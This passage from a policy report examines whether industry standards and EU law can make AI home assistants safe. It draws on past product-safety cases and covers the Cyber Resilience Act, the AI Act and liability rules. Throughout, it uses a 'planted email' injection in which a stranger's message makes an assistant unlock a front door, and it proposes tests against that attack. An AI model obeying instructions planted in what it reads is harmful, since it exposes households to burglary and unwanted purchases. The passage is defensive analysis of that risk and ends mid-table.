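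Much of this evidence exists, because committees record comments and their responses to them. But under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies cooperating in the work, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other's identity and affiliation. A comment submitted in France's name may have come from a French consumer group or from a multinational with an office in Paris. The bodies could publish the comments and the employers' names some months after each standard appears, a delay that would protect frank discussion during the work.

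ETSI published an interim draft of its home assistant standard in April 2026. Once the final version is out, anyone can compare the two to check whether the standard still requires a physical button to turn the microphone back on. If that rule has been removed, they will still need the committee's records to learn who asked for the change.

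## Past cases of public safety requirements in device standards

Outsiders can rarely learn who weakened a draft standard, but they can see what happened to earlier safety requirements. In each of the six cases below, someone tried to use a device or protocol standard to prevent a harm that the companies involved had little commercial reason to prevent. One attempt put a chip in every new American television, and another produced a browser setting that most websites ignored.

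### A chip in every television

In 1996 the US Congress required new televisions with screens of 13 inches or more to include the V-chip, a feature meant to help parents block violent and sexual programmes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made all such sets comply by January 2000. Broadcasters rate their own shows, and each rating travels in the same hidden part of the signal as closed captions, in a format from the electronics industry's own standard. A parent enters a password with the remote control and chooses which ratings to allow, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The television blocks everything else, but parents don't have to use the feature.

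Manufacturers installed the V-chip, but few parents used it. In a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001), 40% of parents owned a television with a V-chip, and 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block programmes. More than half of all parents had used the ratings to decide what their children could watch, so lack of interest doesn't fully explain the low use of the chip.

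Confusion partly explains why more families did not use the V-chip. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2003) interviewed 110 mothers, only seven could name one of the ratings for children's programmes, and five knew that "D" stood for suggestive dialogue. Families who received detailed instructions were significantly more likely to try the chip.

In April 2007 the FCC concluded that the V-chip had limited effectiveness in protecting children from violent programmes (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The broadcasters' association, NAB, objected to judging parents by their use of one tool, since two-thirds said they closely monitored their children's media use. If so, most families were relying on something other than the chip. Improving the chip later would have required help from broadcasters, ratings services and standards groups, according to TV Technology's *Commission reports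 to Congress on kids, content and protection*.

The law required manufacturers to include the chip, which was cheap and didn't make televisions harder to sell. But the law left setup to parents.

### Two standards for portable generators

People use portable generators during power cuts, sometimes in a garage or basement, where the exhaust can kill them. A generator emits carbon monoxide at hundreds of times the rate of a petrol car. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) counted at least 1,332 deaths from 2004 to 2021 (*Safety Standard for Portable Generators*, 2023).

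The CPSC began work on a federal rule in 2006. In November 2016 it proposed cutting generators' carbon monoxide emissions by about 75% to 90%, depending on their size. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) began writing carbon monoxide requirements late that year and published them in April 2018. UL, the safety-testing company, had set up a panel on generators in 2002 and published a stricter standard three months before PGMA's.

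| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on emissions | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shut-off level, averaged over ten minutes | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off level, single reading | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Shut-off system must detect its own faults | No | Yes |
| Deaths averted in simulations | Nearly 100% | 87% |
| Estimated share of sales that complied in 2022 | 5% | 30% |

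The estimates of deaths averted come from a joint project by the CPSC and NIST, the US standards institute. The two agencies simulated how carbon monoxide would have spread in 511 real deaths if the generators had been safer. They ran about 140,000 simulations, using models of 37 houses and three detached garages in 28 kinds of weather. In the simulations, about 69 of the 511 people still died with PGMA's shut-off levels, while almost everyone survived with UL's limits.

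Far more generators met PGMA's weaker standard (30% of sales) than UL's stricter one (5%). If the simulations are right, PGMA's requirements at that share prevent about 26% of the deaths that new generators would otherwise cause (0.30 × 0.87), and UL's would need to reach 26% of sales to prevent as many. Manufacturers mostly chose the more lenient body, much as Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping would predict.

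PGMA reported higher compliance, telling the CPSC that over 68% of the generators its members shipped had the shut-off by the end of 2022. The two figures aren't directly comparable because PGMA's members are a small fraction of manufacturers but account for a substantial share of sales.

The simulations also assume that the shut-off works. CPSC's *Voluntary Standard(s)*, a list of correspondence, includes a 2022 staff letter about a fatal incident involving a generator certified to PGMA's standard. In November 2026 the testing organisation Consumer Reports ran two units of one A-iPower model in an enclosed space, and neither shut off at the dangerous level as advertised (O'Neill, 2026, *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator*). Outdoors, wind can keep the gas away from the sensor while exhaust drifts into a house. About 6% of the recorded deaths involved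 generators running outside, but the simulations included few such cases.

In 2023 the CPSC proposed a rule combining UL's emission limit with PGMA's protections against faults and tampering. The agency estimated that, per generator, the rule would cost about $39 and provide about $273 in benefits. The manufacturer Champion Power Equipment told customers in *#GenerateAction* (2024) that the rule would "effectively ban portable generators" and that the industry's standard already protected against 98.3% of carbon monoxide incidents.

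The rule remains unfinished 20 years after the work began. According to CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, staff were considering whether the agency should adopt the UL and PGMA standards, and planned to send the commissioners a notice about the supporting data in May 2026. CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* lists no notice on generators dated from 20 April to 6 August. The agency's hurricane season warning in May, CPSC (2026), still advised people to look for a certified model.

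Generator deaths haven't visibly fallen. They averaged 85 a year from 2017 to 2019, and the CPSC (2026) put the average at nearly 100 in a winter storm warning. Many older generators without a shut-off are probably still in use, and the number of deaths also depends on storms, so the annual figures can't show how well either standard works.

### The saw that stops at a finger

In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop a table saw when it touches skin. The saw runs a small electrical signal through the blade. When a finger touches the blade and changes the signal, a brake stops the blade in less than five milliseconds, usually leaving a small cut. According to *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017), Gass tried for several years to license the invention to saw manufacturers, then started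 his own company, SawStop. Adler, a CPSC commissioner, supported a rule requiring such protection.

UL's panel on electric tools received two safety proposals at its first meeting, in February 2003. One would have required saws to detect contact with a person and react. The other was for a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that helps stop wood from being thrown back at the user. Europe already required riving knives. UL added the riving knife to its standard in January 2005, according to CPSC's *Table Saws* (2008).

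Contact detection did much worse. UL spent almost five years developing a test, then held votes in 2015 and 2016 on limiting the cut to 4 millimetres when a dummy finger approached the blade at one metre per second. The proposal failed both times, despite support from CPSC staff. Adler says industry participants overwhelmingly voted against the technology each time.

The industry did accept better blade guards, which UL's standard required from 2010. But hospital emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). The agency also found no statistically significant change in injuries per saw. People remove the guards to see the blade better or to make certain cuts. The manufacturers' trade group analysed 299 accidents and found that 35% involved saws with the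 new guards. In more than half of those accidents, the user had removed the guard.

The CPSC estimated that requiring table saws to stop on contact with a finger would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. But most of the benefit would go to the injured and the public, while saw manufacturers would have to redesign their products and risk losing sales. The Power Tool Institute, a trade group, warned in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that prices would more than double and some companies might leave the market. Bench saws, which make up about 79% of the market, start at $129, so even a moderately expensive brake would greatly increase the cost of the cheapest models.

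Patents made the dispute worse. Bosch sold a saw with a rival system until January 2017, when SawStop won an order blocking imports of the saw into the United States. Manufacturers also complained that SawStop wouldn't license its technology, according to ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*. Gass's side had tried to sell licences years earlier, so each side could blame the other. A rule would have helped SawStop because it held important patents, which gave its competitors a reason to oppose the rule even if they accepted the safety case.

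US law also gives manufacturers a reason to support a mild voluntary standard. If companies have adopted a voluntary standard, the CPSC can't impose its own rule unless it finds that the standard won't adequately reduce the risk or that too few companies will comply. Saw and generator manufacturers pointed to their voluntary standards when they opposed federal rules. The CPSC rejected that argument in its 2023 proposals, but neither became law.

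In August 2025, under new leadership, CPSC announced that it was dropping the saw rule along with several others. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* gives general reasons for this policy, including unnecessary costs, less consumer choice and reduced competition. The formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), ending work that had begun with SawStop's petition in 2003.

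### Alerts for hidden trackers

Apple's AirTag, launched in April 2021, helps people find lost keys by sending signals that nearby Apple devices pick up and report. A stalker can also hide one in someone's bag to track them. Apple included alerts for iPhone users from the start, but Android users had no equivalent protection. An AirTag separated from its owner also makes a noise when moved, and after criticism Apple shortened the delay before this happens from three days to between 8 and 24 hours. A software update applied the change to AirTags people already owned.

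A safety feature that worked on only one brand of phone left many potential victims of unwanted tracking unprotected, so protecting them required a common standard. In May 2023 Apple and Google published a draft specification for detecting unwanted trackers, with support from rivals such as Samsung and Tile. It covered how phones recognise a tracker that is travelling with someone other than its owner, how the victim can make it play a sound, and how to disable it. A year later, both companies released alerts for unwanted trackers on iPhones and most Android phones. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group to develop an open standard from the draft.

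Apple and Google had good reasons to cooperate. Newspapers had reported stalking cases, victims had sued Apple, and the remedy was mainly software that the two companies already controlled. Making trackers detectable by strangers would stop few people from buying them for their keys, though it did make them less useful for tracking thieves.

The number of victims the alerts protect is much less clear than the number of phones that have them. A victim has to notice the alert, understand it and find the tracker, and the phone may miss a tracker altogether. Stalkers can also use modified devices. In February 2022, before the joint specification, the security researcher Fabian Bräunlein built a tracker that used Apple's network but kept changing its identity. It followed a consenting iPhone user for more than five days without setting off an alert.

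### The same request with and without a law

Do Not Track was a short message from a browser asking websites not to track the user. Privacy researchers proposed it in 2009, and the US Federal Trade Commission backed it in 2010. Browser makers could add it with very little work. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, formed a group to agree on how the message should work and what websites must do when they receive it.

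The W3C group defined the Do Not Track message fairly easily, but it couldn't agree on what websites had to do when they received it, because advertising companies would lose money if they stopped collecting data. Privacy advocates wanted limits on collection, while advertisers preferred limits on how they used the data. In 2012 Microsoft said it would turn the setting on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertisers objected that the message would no longer express a user's choice. The main US advertising alliance left the group in 2013. Most websites ignored the message, and no general US law required them to obey it. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

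Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020 by a coalition of privacy groups, publishers and browser makers, sends a very similar message. It lets users ask websites not to sell or share their data, which California residents already had a legal right to do. California's attorney general brought a case against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because it hadn't treated the signal as a request to opt out, and in August 2022 Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle. Colorado has required many companies to honour the signal since July 2024. A California law signed in 2025 will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027.

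The newer signal probably did better than Do Not Track because a state could fine companies that ignored it. The technology had hardly changed, and the signal still threatened advertising revenue. But the newer signal is also narrower, and public concern about privacy had grown, so the law may not explain the whole difference.

### Which conditions went with success

A visible harm, a cheap remedy, pressure from government and little threat to revenue all seem likely to help a safety requirement.

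| Case | Visible harm? | Cheap remedy? | Government pressure | Threat to revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Disputed | Yes | A federal law | Small for set makers | In all new sets above a certain size, but little used |
| Generators | Yes | Fairly | A proposed federal rule | Moderate | Industry adopted the weaker standard more widely |
| Table saws | Yes | No | A proposed federal rule, later withdrawn | Large | Panel rejected the requirement |
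| Tracker alerts | Yes | Yes | Public criticism and lawsuits, but no specific rule | Small | On most phones, with uncertain effects |
| Do Not Track | Hard to see | Yes for browsers | Regulators' support, but no general duty | Large for advertisers | Most websites ignored it |
| Global Privacy Control | Hard to see | Yes for browsers | State laws with penalties | Large for advertisers | Binding on many companies in some states |

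Neither visible harm nor government pressure fully explains which requirements succeeded. Severed fingers are among the most visible product injuries, yet the saw requirement failed. Government pressure seems to have prompted generator manufacturers to act in 2016, but similar pressure on saw manufacturers led only to better guards.

The results fit better with how much the standard would cost the companies whose cooperation it needed. Criticism or a proposed rule could be enough when that cost was small, but only a law with penalties worked when it was large. The best evidence is the two proposals that UL's saw panel heard at the same meeting, because both concerned the same product. The panel adopted the metal plate within two years and never adopted the brake. This comparison isn't perfect, since Europe already required the plate and nobody could use a patent to control the whole market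 for plates.

Six chosen cases can't establish a general rule. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. The cases are also well known because they involved long fights or large companies, so the sample excludes the many safety clauses that committees adopted with little argument. All but the tracker alerts depended mainly on American law and politics, and a European committee working under a product safety law may behave differently.

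A search for patterns in these six cases could also find one by chance. If a condition has no effect and a coin toss decides whether it is present in each case, it has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the success or failure of all six. Testing 20 such conditions gives about a 27% chance of at least one perfect match. A better study would take every safety proposal a set of committees received over ten years, including those they rejected early, and have people judge the cost of each before learning the result.

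Companies sometimes write useful safety requirements for their own products without a law in force, as they did with the generator standards and tracker alerts. But the saw votes show that a committee may not adopt a requirement even if it has a large public benefit and a working test.

### Confirmations and permission limits at home

A limit on what the assistant may do with a front-door lock seems similar to the tracker alerts, because it needs mostly software and platform companies earn little from letting an assistant unlock a door without asking. A confirmation step costs more, because the lock needs a reliable way to reach a resident's phone, and some customers will find the requests annoying. Still, a confirmation step is more like the generator shut-off than the saw brake. The second premise, that committees would adopt useful requirements, is therefore fairly plausible for door locks.

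Requiring confirmation for purchases is closer to the Do Not Track case. Amazon, which sits on the Connectivity Standards Alliance's board, sells both home assistants and the goods people buy through them. If an assistant has to ask before each order, some customers will change their minds and Amazon will lose those sales. A committee might accept a confirmation requirement for unlocking doors but reject one for purchases, which would probably need to be backed by law.

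The default setting matters as much as the feature. Suppose residents wrongly approve one malicious request in 20, so confirmation stops 95% of malicious attempts to open the door. If households have to turn confirmation on and only 17% do, as with V-chip owners in 2001, it stops about 16% of attempts overall. If it is on by default and half of households turn it off, it stops about 48%. A standard should therefore require new assistants to start without permission to unlock an outside door, so that households are protected without changing any settings.

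The saw guards suggest that people will remove a safeguard that gets in their way. If a lock asks for approval ten times a day, its owner will probably turn off the confirmation step within a week. Permission limits can avoid this problem, because a household that never wants its assistant to unlock the door won't notice a limit that prevents it. For other households, drafters should keep the list of actions that need approval short. They could also borrow from PGMA's standard, which requires a generator to stop if its carbon monoxide sensor fails and requires the sensor to be hard to disable. Likewise, a lock that can't reach a resident's phone should reject the assistant's command, and the assistant should have no way to change that setting.

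A burglary that began with a planted email could be hard to recognise because the door would show no damage, so public pressure may be slow to build. By contrast, investigators identified the generator deaths because they could find the generator and measure the carbon monoxide. Logs showing the source of each command would help investigators recognise these burglaries, and a committee might require logs before it requires confirmation because they hardly affect revenue.

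Drafters who can't win a vote on a requirement can still publish a test. After the saw ballots failed, UL released its method for measuring the cut as a recommended practice in July 2017. The CPSC had already based its proposed rule on UL's work. A committee could likewise publish the lock test that replaces the model with a program that obeys every email. Retailers and consumer groups could run the test immediately, and it would be ready if a government later decided to require devices to pass it.

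## What makes a standard binding on the devices people buy

A lock maker can ignore a published test unless doing so costs it money. It might be fined, lose a contract with a large buyer, lose sales because a platform warns customers about uncertified locks, or be ordered by a court to pay damages after a burglary. The third premise, that a standard would bind the devices people buy, holds only if at least one of these pressures is strong.

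The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will put heavy pressure on makers of home assistants to follow standards by making the alternatives slower and more expensive, though it doesn't require them to follow any.

### From a legal duty to a laboratory test

A standard gains its force under the Act in five steps:

1. The law sets essential requirements, which are short duties that a connected product must meet before sale.
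2. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn those duties into detailed requirements and tests.
3. The bodies write and adopt a harmonised standard.
4. The Commission compares the standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Authorities must then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is the presumption of conformity.

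The European Union's essential requirements include secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. Products must also protect commands against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user", which appears to cover the planted email, since a stranger's message makes the assistant unlock the front door. A maker could reply that the email prompts a new command rather than altering an existing one. The requirements also apply only "where applicable", in light of the maker's own risk assessment, so a lot depends on the standard.

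The Act also requires an opt-out from logging, so ETSI's draft for home assistants has to let users turn logging off.

In February 2025, the Commission requested 41 standards, including one for home assistants, one for smart locks, cameras and alarms, and one for toys that talk, film or track a child's location. ETSI is writing those three.

Step four, the Commission's citation, is easy to overlook, but a published standard creates no presumption without it. The first standard supporting the Act appeared in November 2026. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), reported on 30 July that the Commission hadn't yet cited a standard under the Act for any product, and advised manufacturers to watch for the citation rather than the drafting deadline.

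### When a maker may check its own assistant

Makers of most connected products, such as smart lamps, may assess their own products even if they do not follow a standard. Home assistants, smart locks and talking toys belong to the first class of "important" products. Their makers may self-assess only if they fully apply a cited harmonised standard, a specification written by the Commission, or a European cybersecurity certification scheme at the "substantial" level or higher.

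Otherwise, the maker must go to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national government. The notified body either examines the design and samples of the product or assesses the maker's whole quality system. If the maker has applied only part of a standard, the notified body checks the remaining requirements.

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to European Standards Organisations* (2024) presented the chance to avoid outside assessment as a particular benefit of standards for this class. The incentive is strong because a company that follows the standard avoids the assessor's fee and the wait.

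But makers that follow the standard are rewarded with less scrutiny. If the final standard for assistants doesn't test for planted emails, a maker can follow it and declare its own product compliant without an outsider ever examining the problem. A notified body working directly from the legal duty to protect commands might have asked about it.

The rule also has two exceptions. The maker of a free and open-source assistant may assess its own product without a standard if it publishes the technical documentation. The second exception, which could matter more in ordinary homes, is that a product's class depends on its core function, so building an assistant into a fridge doesn't by itself move the fridge into the important class. An assistant that can unlock the front door could therefore need a standard or an outside check in a speaker but not in a fridge.

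### The dates

| Date | What happens under the Act |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on notified bodies apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting |
| 31 December 2026 | Proposed deadline for the standards on assistants, locks and toys |
| 30 October 2027 | Deadline for most of the general standards |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining rules apply |

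The December 2026 deadline comes from the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026), which proposed a two-month extension. In August, Poireault reported that ETSI expected to have final versions by December.

The general standard on protecting commands from manipulation is due only six weeks before the Act fully applies. A company launching a speaker that winter will have finished designing it long before the general standard is due, so it will have to rely mostly on the specific standard for assistants.

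Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Changing a product's intended purpose counts as a substantial modification, so an update that turns an old music speaker into an agent that unlocks doors might bring it under the Act.

The reporting duty already covers older devices. If a maker learns that a burglar used a planted email to open a customer's door, it probably has to report the flaw. Such reports could help authorities recognise burglaries that leave no damage.

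### Toys and radio devices under the AI Act

The Cyber Resilience Act concerns attackers. The EU AI Act could also cover an agent's own bad choices, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. AI in a consumer product can become high-risk through what the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route. It has three conditions:

- The AI is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product.
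- The product falls under one of the EU product laws that the AI Act lists, which include those on toys and radio equipment.
- That product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

A smart speaker counts as radio equipment because it uses Wi-Fi, but that meets only the second condition. The first depends on the meaning of "safety component". The definition before the 2026 amendment, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that stops a toy robot before it traps a child's fingers clearly qualifies. A teddy bear's chatbot has no safety function, but it arguably endangers a child if it fails by telling the child where to find knives. The failure of an agent that can unlock a door arguably endangers property.

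The third condition excludes many devices from the high-risk category, because makers of toys and radio equipment can often assess their own products if they apply the right standards. However, the 2024 text of the AI Act lets makers of high-risk products do this only if they also apply standards covering the Act's requirements, which suggests that a product can be high-risk even when its maker could avoid an outside assessment. An ordinary home assistant is probably still not high-risk, but the status of some AI toys is uncertain.

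The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, partly because standards were missing.

The amendment also took machinery, such as robot lawnmowers, out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery law instead. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, note that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. They also warn that further narrowing the definition of a safety component could exclude even the AI that helps a forklift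 brake. Under a definition that narrow, a talking toy bear would probably be excluded too.

Even a high-risk product can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, if its declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary level of protection. A gap in a security standard could therefore carry over to AI Act compliance, although the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness would still apply.

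### What the state can do about a weak standard

The Commission has already limited the effect of a standard it considered too weak in places. In January 2025 it cited all three parts of EN 18031, a security standard for radio equipment, but with restrictions. The standard supports rules that have applied since August 2025 and will end on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act takes over, as CAICT's *EU* (2026) reports.

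The standard allowed some devices to let users go without a password, but the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from devices that did. It also withheld the presumption from toys and childcare products that didn't give parents or guardians control over access. For equipment that handles money, it decided that none of the standard's listed methods of securing updates was enough by itself. Makers whose products fell under a restriction had to use a notified body.

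The Commission could do the same with the standard for home assistants, withholding the presumption of conformity from any assistant that lets a stranger's message trigger a harmful function without a resident's approval. The duty to protect commands from manipulation would give it a legal basis for this, but not for the case of the cat in the microwave, because nobody manipulated the robot's instructions.

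If a national government or the European Parliament formally objects to a standard, the Commission decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. An objection can begin with a single product. If a national authority takes an assistant off the market, it must tell the Commission whether the product or the standard is at fault. Other countries have three months to object to the ban. If there is a dispute, the Commission has nine months from the original notification to decide whether the ban was justified. If it finds the standard at fault, it starts the formal objection procedure.

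The Commission can also write "common specifications", which create the same presumption as a harmonised standard. It may do so only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't comply with it. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or expected within a reasonable time. When the Commission later cites a standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal its own specification.

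Common specifications are more a remedy for missing standards than for weak ones. If ETSI delivers a standard that complies with the request but has no confirmation rule, the Commission can't write a competing specification just because it wanted a stronger text.

### Who should write the rule

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, would give the Commission a larger role. Both have taken part in the European work on AI standards, and they argue that the process lacks adequate scrutiny and lets well-resourced companies shape the results. Under their proposal, described in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, standards bodies would keep the work that mainly makes products compatible or provides minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would lead the drafting of common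 specifications where the interests of providers and other people conflict directly, or where the need to protect those people is politically contested.

The proposal would divide the rules for a household agent between ETSI and the Commission. A rule that a lock must wait for a resident's approval looks like minimum safety protection, so ETSI could write it. A rule that an assistant must ask before buying anything involves a conflict between the household's interests and the retailer's, so it belongs with the Commission. The Commission would also decide what a toy may discuss with a six-year-old. This division fits the past cases fairly well, since committees did worst when a requirement threatened their members' revenue. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for deciding which body writes which rules.

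The main reply is that the Commission would need the same engineers. It employs few people who know how a lock behaves when its battery is low, and the companies it consulted would still have an interest in the answer. Hennessy and Mügge add that the Commission's options depend on its relationship with each standards body, and that strong intervention carries a risk to legitimacy. Yeung and Shaw could answer that the system has already lost some legitimacy by letting private committees settle political questions.

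Public authorities can weaken protections, just as a captured standards committee can. For example, elected legislators took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules. But when legislators make a change like this, people can see who made it and vote against them.

For locks, it may be enough to put one sentence in the law, such as "an automated agent may not unlock an outside door without a person's approval", and leave the tests to ETSI. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't let the Commission add essential requirements. That would take a new law, and the Commission's first scheduled review of the Act isn't due until December 2030. A country can't impose the rule alone either, because governments may not block compliant products over matters the Act covers. They may still set stricter security requirements for certain purchases and uses, so a public housing agency could probably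 require a person's approval for unlocking on the locks it buys.

One complaint about private rule-making, that people must pay to read the rules, has weakened. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case about campaigners' request for free access to toy safety standards.

### Britain, the United States and the Matter logo

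Britain wrote a few security rules directly into law. Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to avoid universal default passwords, publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and state how long they will provide security updates. A maker can comply by meeting the corresponding parts of ETSI's 2020 standard for consumer devices.

This approach is clear and came into force years before the EU's broader law. But its requirements, though legally binding, are not demanding. It shares that standard's weakness against the planted email, and a maker may legally promise updates for only a very short period as long as it states the period.

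The United States chose a voluntary label. In March 2024 the FCC created the Cyber Trust Mark for wireless consumer devices, based on security criteria from NIST. Shoppers would be able to scan a code beside the mark to see information such as how long a product will receive updates. The FCC chose the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator in December 2024, then opened an investigation into its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before shoppers could find the mark on products.

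The mark's strongest support came from government purchasing. Presidential orders called for connected consumer devices sold to the federal government to carry the mark by 4 January 2027. UL Solutions withdrew about a year before that date, leaving the programme without a lead administrator. A label that depends on one agency and one contractor can stall even when nobody objects to its security criteria.

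The Connectivity Standards Alliance can enforce its rules without a government. It can refuse the Matter logo to products that fail its tests, and the setup app can warn residents that a device, such as a lock, is uncertified. In January 2025, Apple, Google and Samsung agreed to accept the Alliance's test results for their own compatibility badges, so a maker whose product fails could lose several badges at once.

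| Route | Is it compulsory? | What a maker risks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, fully from December 2027 | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
| British product security law | Yes, since April 2024 | Fines, withdrawal or recall |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No, apart from planned rules for federal suppliers | No label |
| Matter logo | No | No logo, and possible warnings during setup |

The Alliance could make a confirmation rule a condition of its logo, and for locks this might work faster than any law. But a maker could still sell a lock without the logo that works only with its own app. Competition law also limits what an alliance can do. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that a steel company could face antitrust liability for helping to pack a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a safety code. A confirmation rule would be easier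 to defend if it had a published test that any maker could pass.

### Who checks, and how often

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, each EU country appoints a market surveillance authority. The authority can demand design documents, order a maker to fix a product, and have the product withdrawn or recalled. Authorities must also carry out "sweeps", in which several countries check the same kind of product at once. Their inspectors may buy samples undercover. The Act sets no minimum number of sweeps or samples.

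Retailers must also check that a product has the CE mark, the maker's sign that it meets EU law, and must stop selling a product if they have reason to believe it doesn't comply. But if the maker of a speaker assessed it themselves, the mark shows only that the maker has declared it compliant.

The Act's main rules don't apply yet, so it has no record of results. Earlier cases show that authorities can act against connected products, sometimes after others have found the problem. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council published tests showing that a stranger with a phone could talk to a child through a doll called My Friend Cayla. Two months later the German network regulator banned the doll under a law against hidden surveillance equipment rather than a toy standard. In 2019 Iceland reported that an attacker could use a children's smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One, to locate or call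 a child, and the EU's alert system listed the watch for recall.

Online sales make standards harder to enforce. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade group, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80% of them failed EU safety standards. The group's members compete with those sellers, and the sample may not represent all toys sold online, but such a high failure rate suggests that some sellers don't expect anyone to check their toys.

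The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over once turnover passes €600 million. Whether that deters a maker depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose authorities test 2% of speaker models each year and a model stays on sale for three years. The chance that they test it at least once is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

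If the test always finds the fault and a smaller maker always gets the maximum fine of €15 million, its expected fine is about €880,000. A company that saves €1 million by leaving out a safeguard would still profit on average. The cost of a recall could erase that profit, while a smaller fine or a missed fault would make cheating more attractive. Authorities could improve their odds of catching violations by focusing on products that control locks and by using the test program that obeys every email, which would take minutes per speaker.

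### Shelter for an unsafe product

The most serious objection to presumption of conformity is that it could protect a maker whose product meets a weak standard. After a burglary, the maker could point out that it followed every clause of the ETSI standard, and an authority would have to overcome the presumption in the maker's favour.

The Cyber Resilience Act limits this protection. If an authority finds that a product poses both a significant cybersecurity risk and a risk to people's health or safety or to certain other public interests, it must require measures even if the product complies with the Act. Those measures can include a recall. An assistant that opens front doors for strangers could well pose both risks. The EU's general product safety law can apply to dangers the Act doesn't cover, such as a household robot that injures a toddler without any cyberattack. That law requires assessors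 to consider a product's learning and predictive functions where relevant.

These powers protect future buyers, but they don't compensate the family whose door opened. The family would need to rely on product liability law, which is about to change in the EU. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to implement Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

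Meeting a standard is not a complete defence under the directive. A court must consider the relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, as well as the safety people are entitled to expect. A maker can escape liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. This should seldom help a maker who followed a harmonised standard, since the standard is voluntary and rarely prevents a company from adding a safeguard. Similarly, complying with a US federal consumer product safety rule doesn't by itself remove a company's liability under common law.

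A maker can lose more by failing to meet a requirement than it gains by meeting it. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A clear legal rule on confirming unlock commands would therefore help victims who sue as well as regulators. The maker can't reduce its liability just because a criminal exploited the flaw. The supplier of a defective component, which could be the AI model, may also be liable.

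The directive has gaps that matter for household agents. It covers injury, damaged or destroyed property, and lost or corrupted data, but not purely financial losses such as an unwanted £500 purchase. It also doesn't cover a breach of privacy by itself. It may not cover the burglary either, because a thief who steals a necklace hasn't obviously damaged or destroyed it. The family might have to rely on its insurer or a claim under contract law.

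Proving a defect may be the hardest part of a claim. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But a family generally has three years to bring a claim, while ETSI's draft allows an assistant to delete the record of the unlocking after 28 days, and sometimes sooner.

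## Whether standards can keep up with changing AI models

The fourth premise is that a standard would be ready in time and that devices would still meet it after software updates. A speaker that opened a family's door may be running a different AI model by the time the family's claim reaches a court. A committee could satisfy one part of the premise without the other. It might quickly publish a test of AI models whose results no longer apply after the next update, or spend six years on a rule about locks that then holds for decades.

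### How long a standard takes

People who work on formal standards often say that a new one takes 18 to 36 months. Among the projects that ISO (2026) listed as new in April, a specification for coalbed methane wells is scheduled to take 24 months and a framework for describing AI systems is scheduled to take 36. Actual durations vary more than planned ones.

| Document | What the figure measures | Months |
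|---|---|---|
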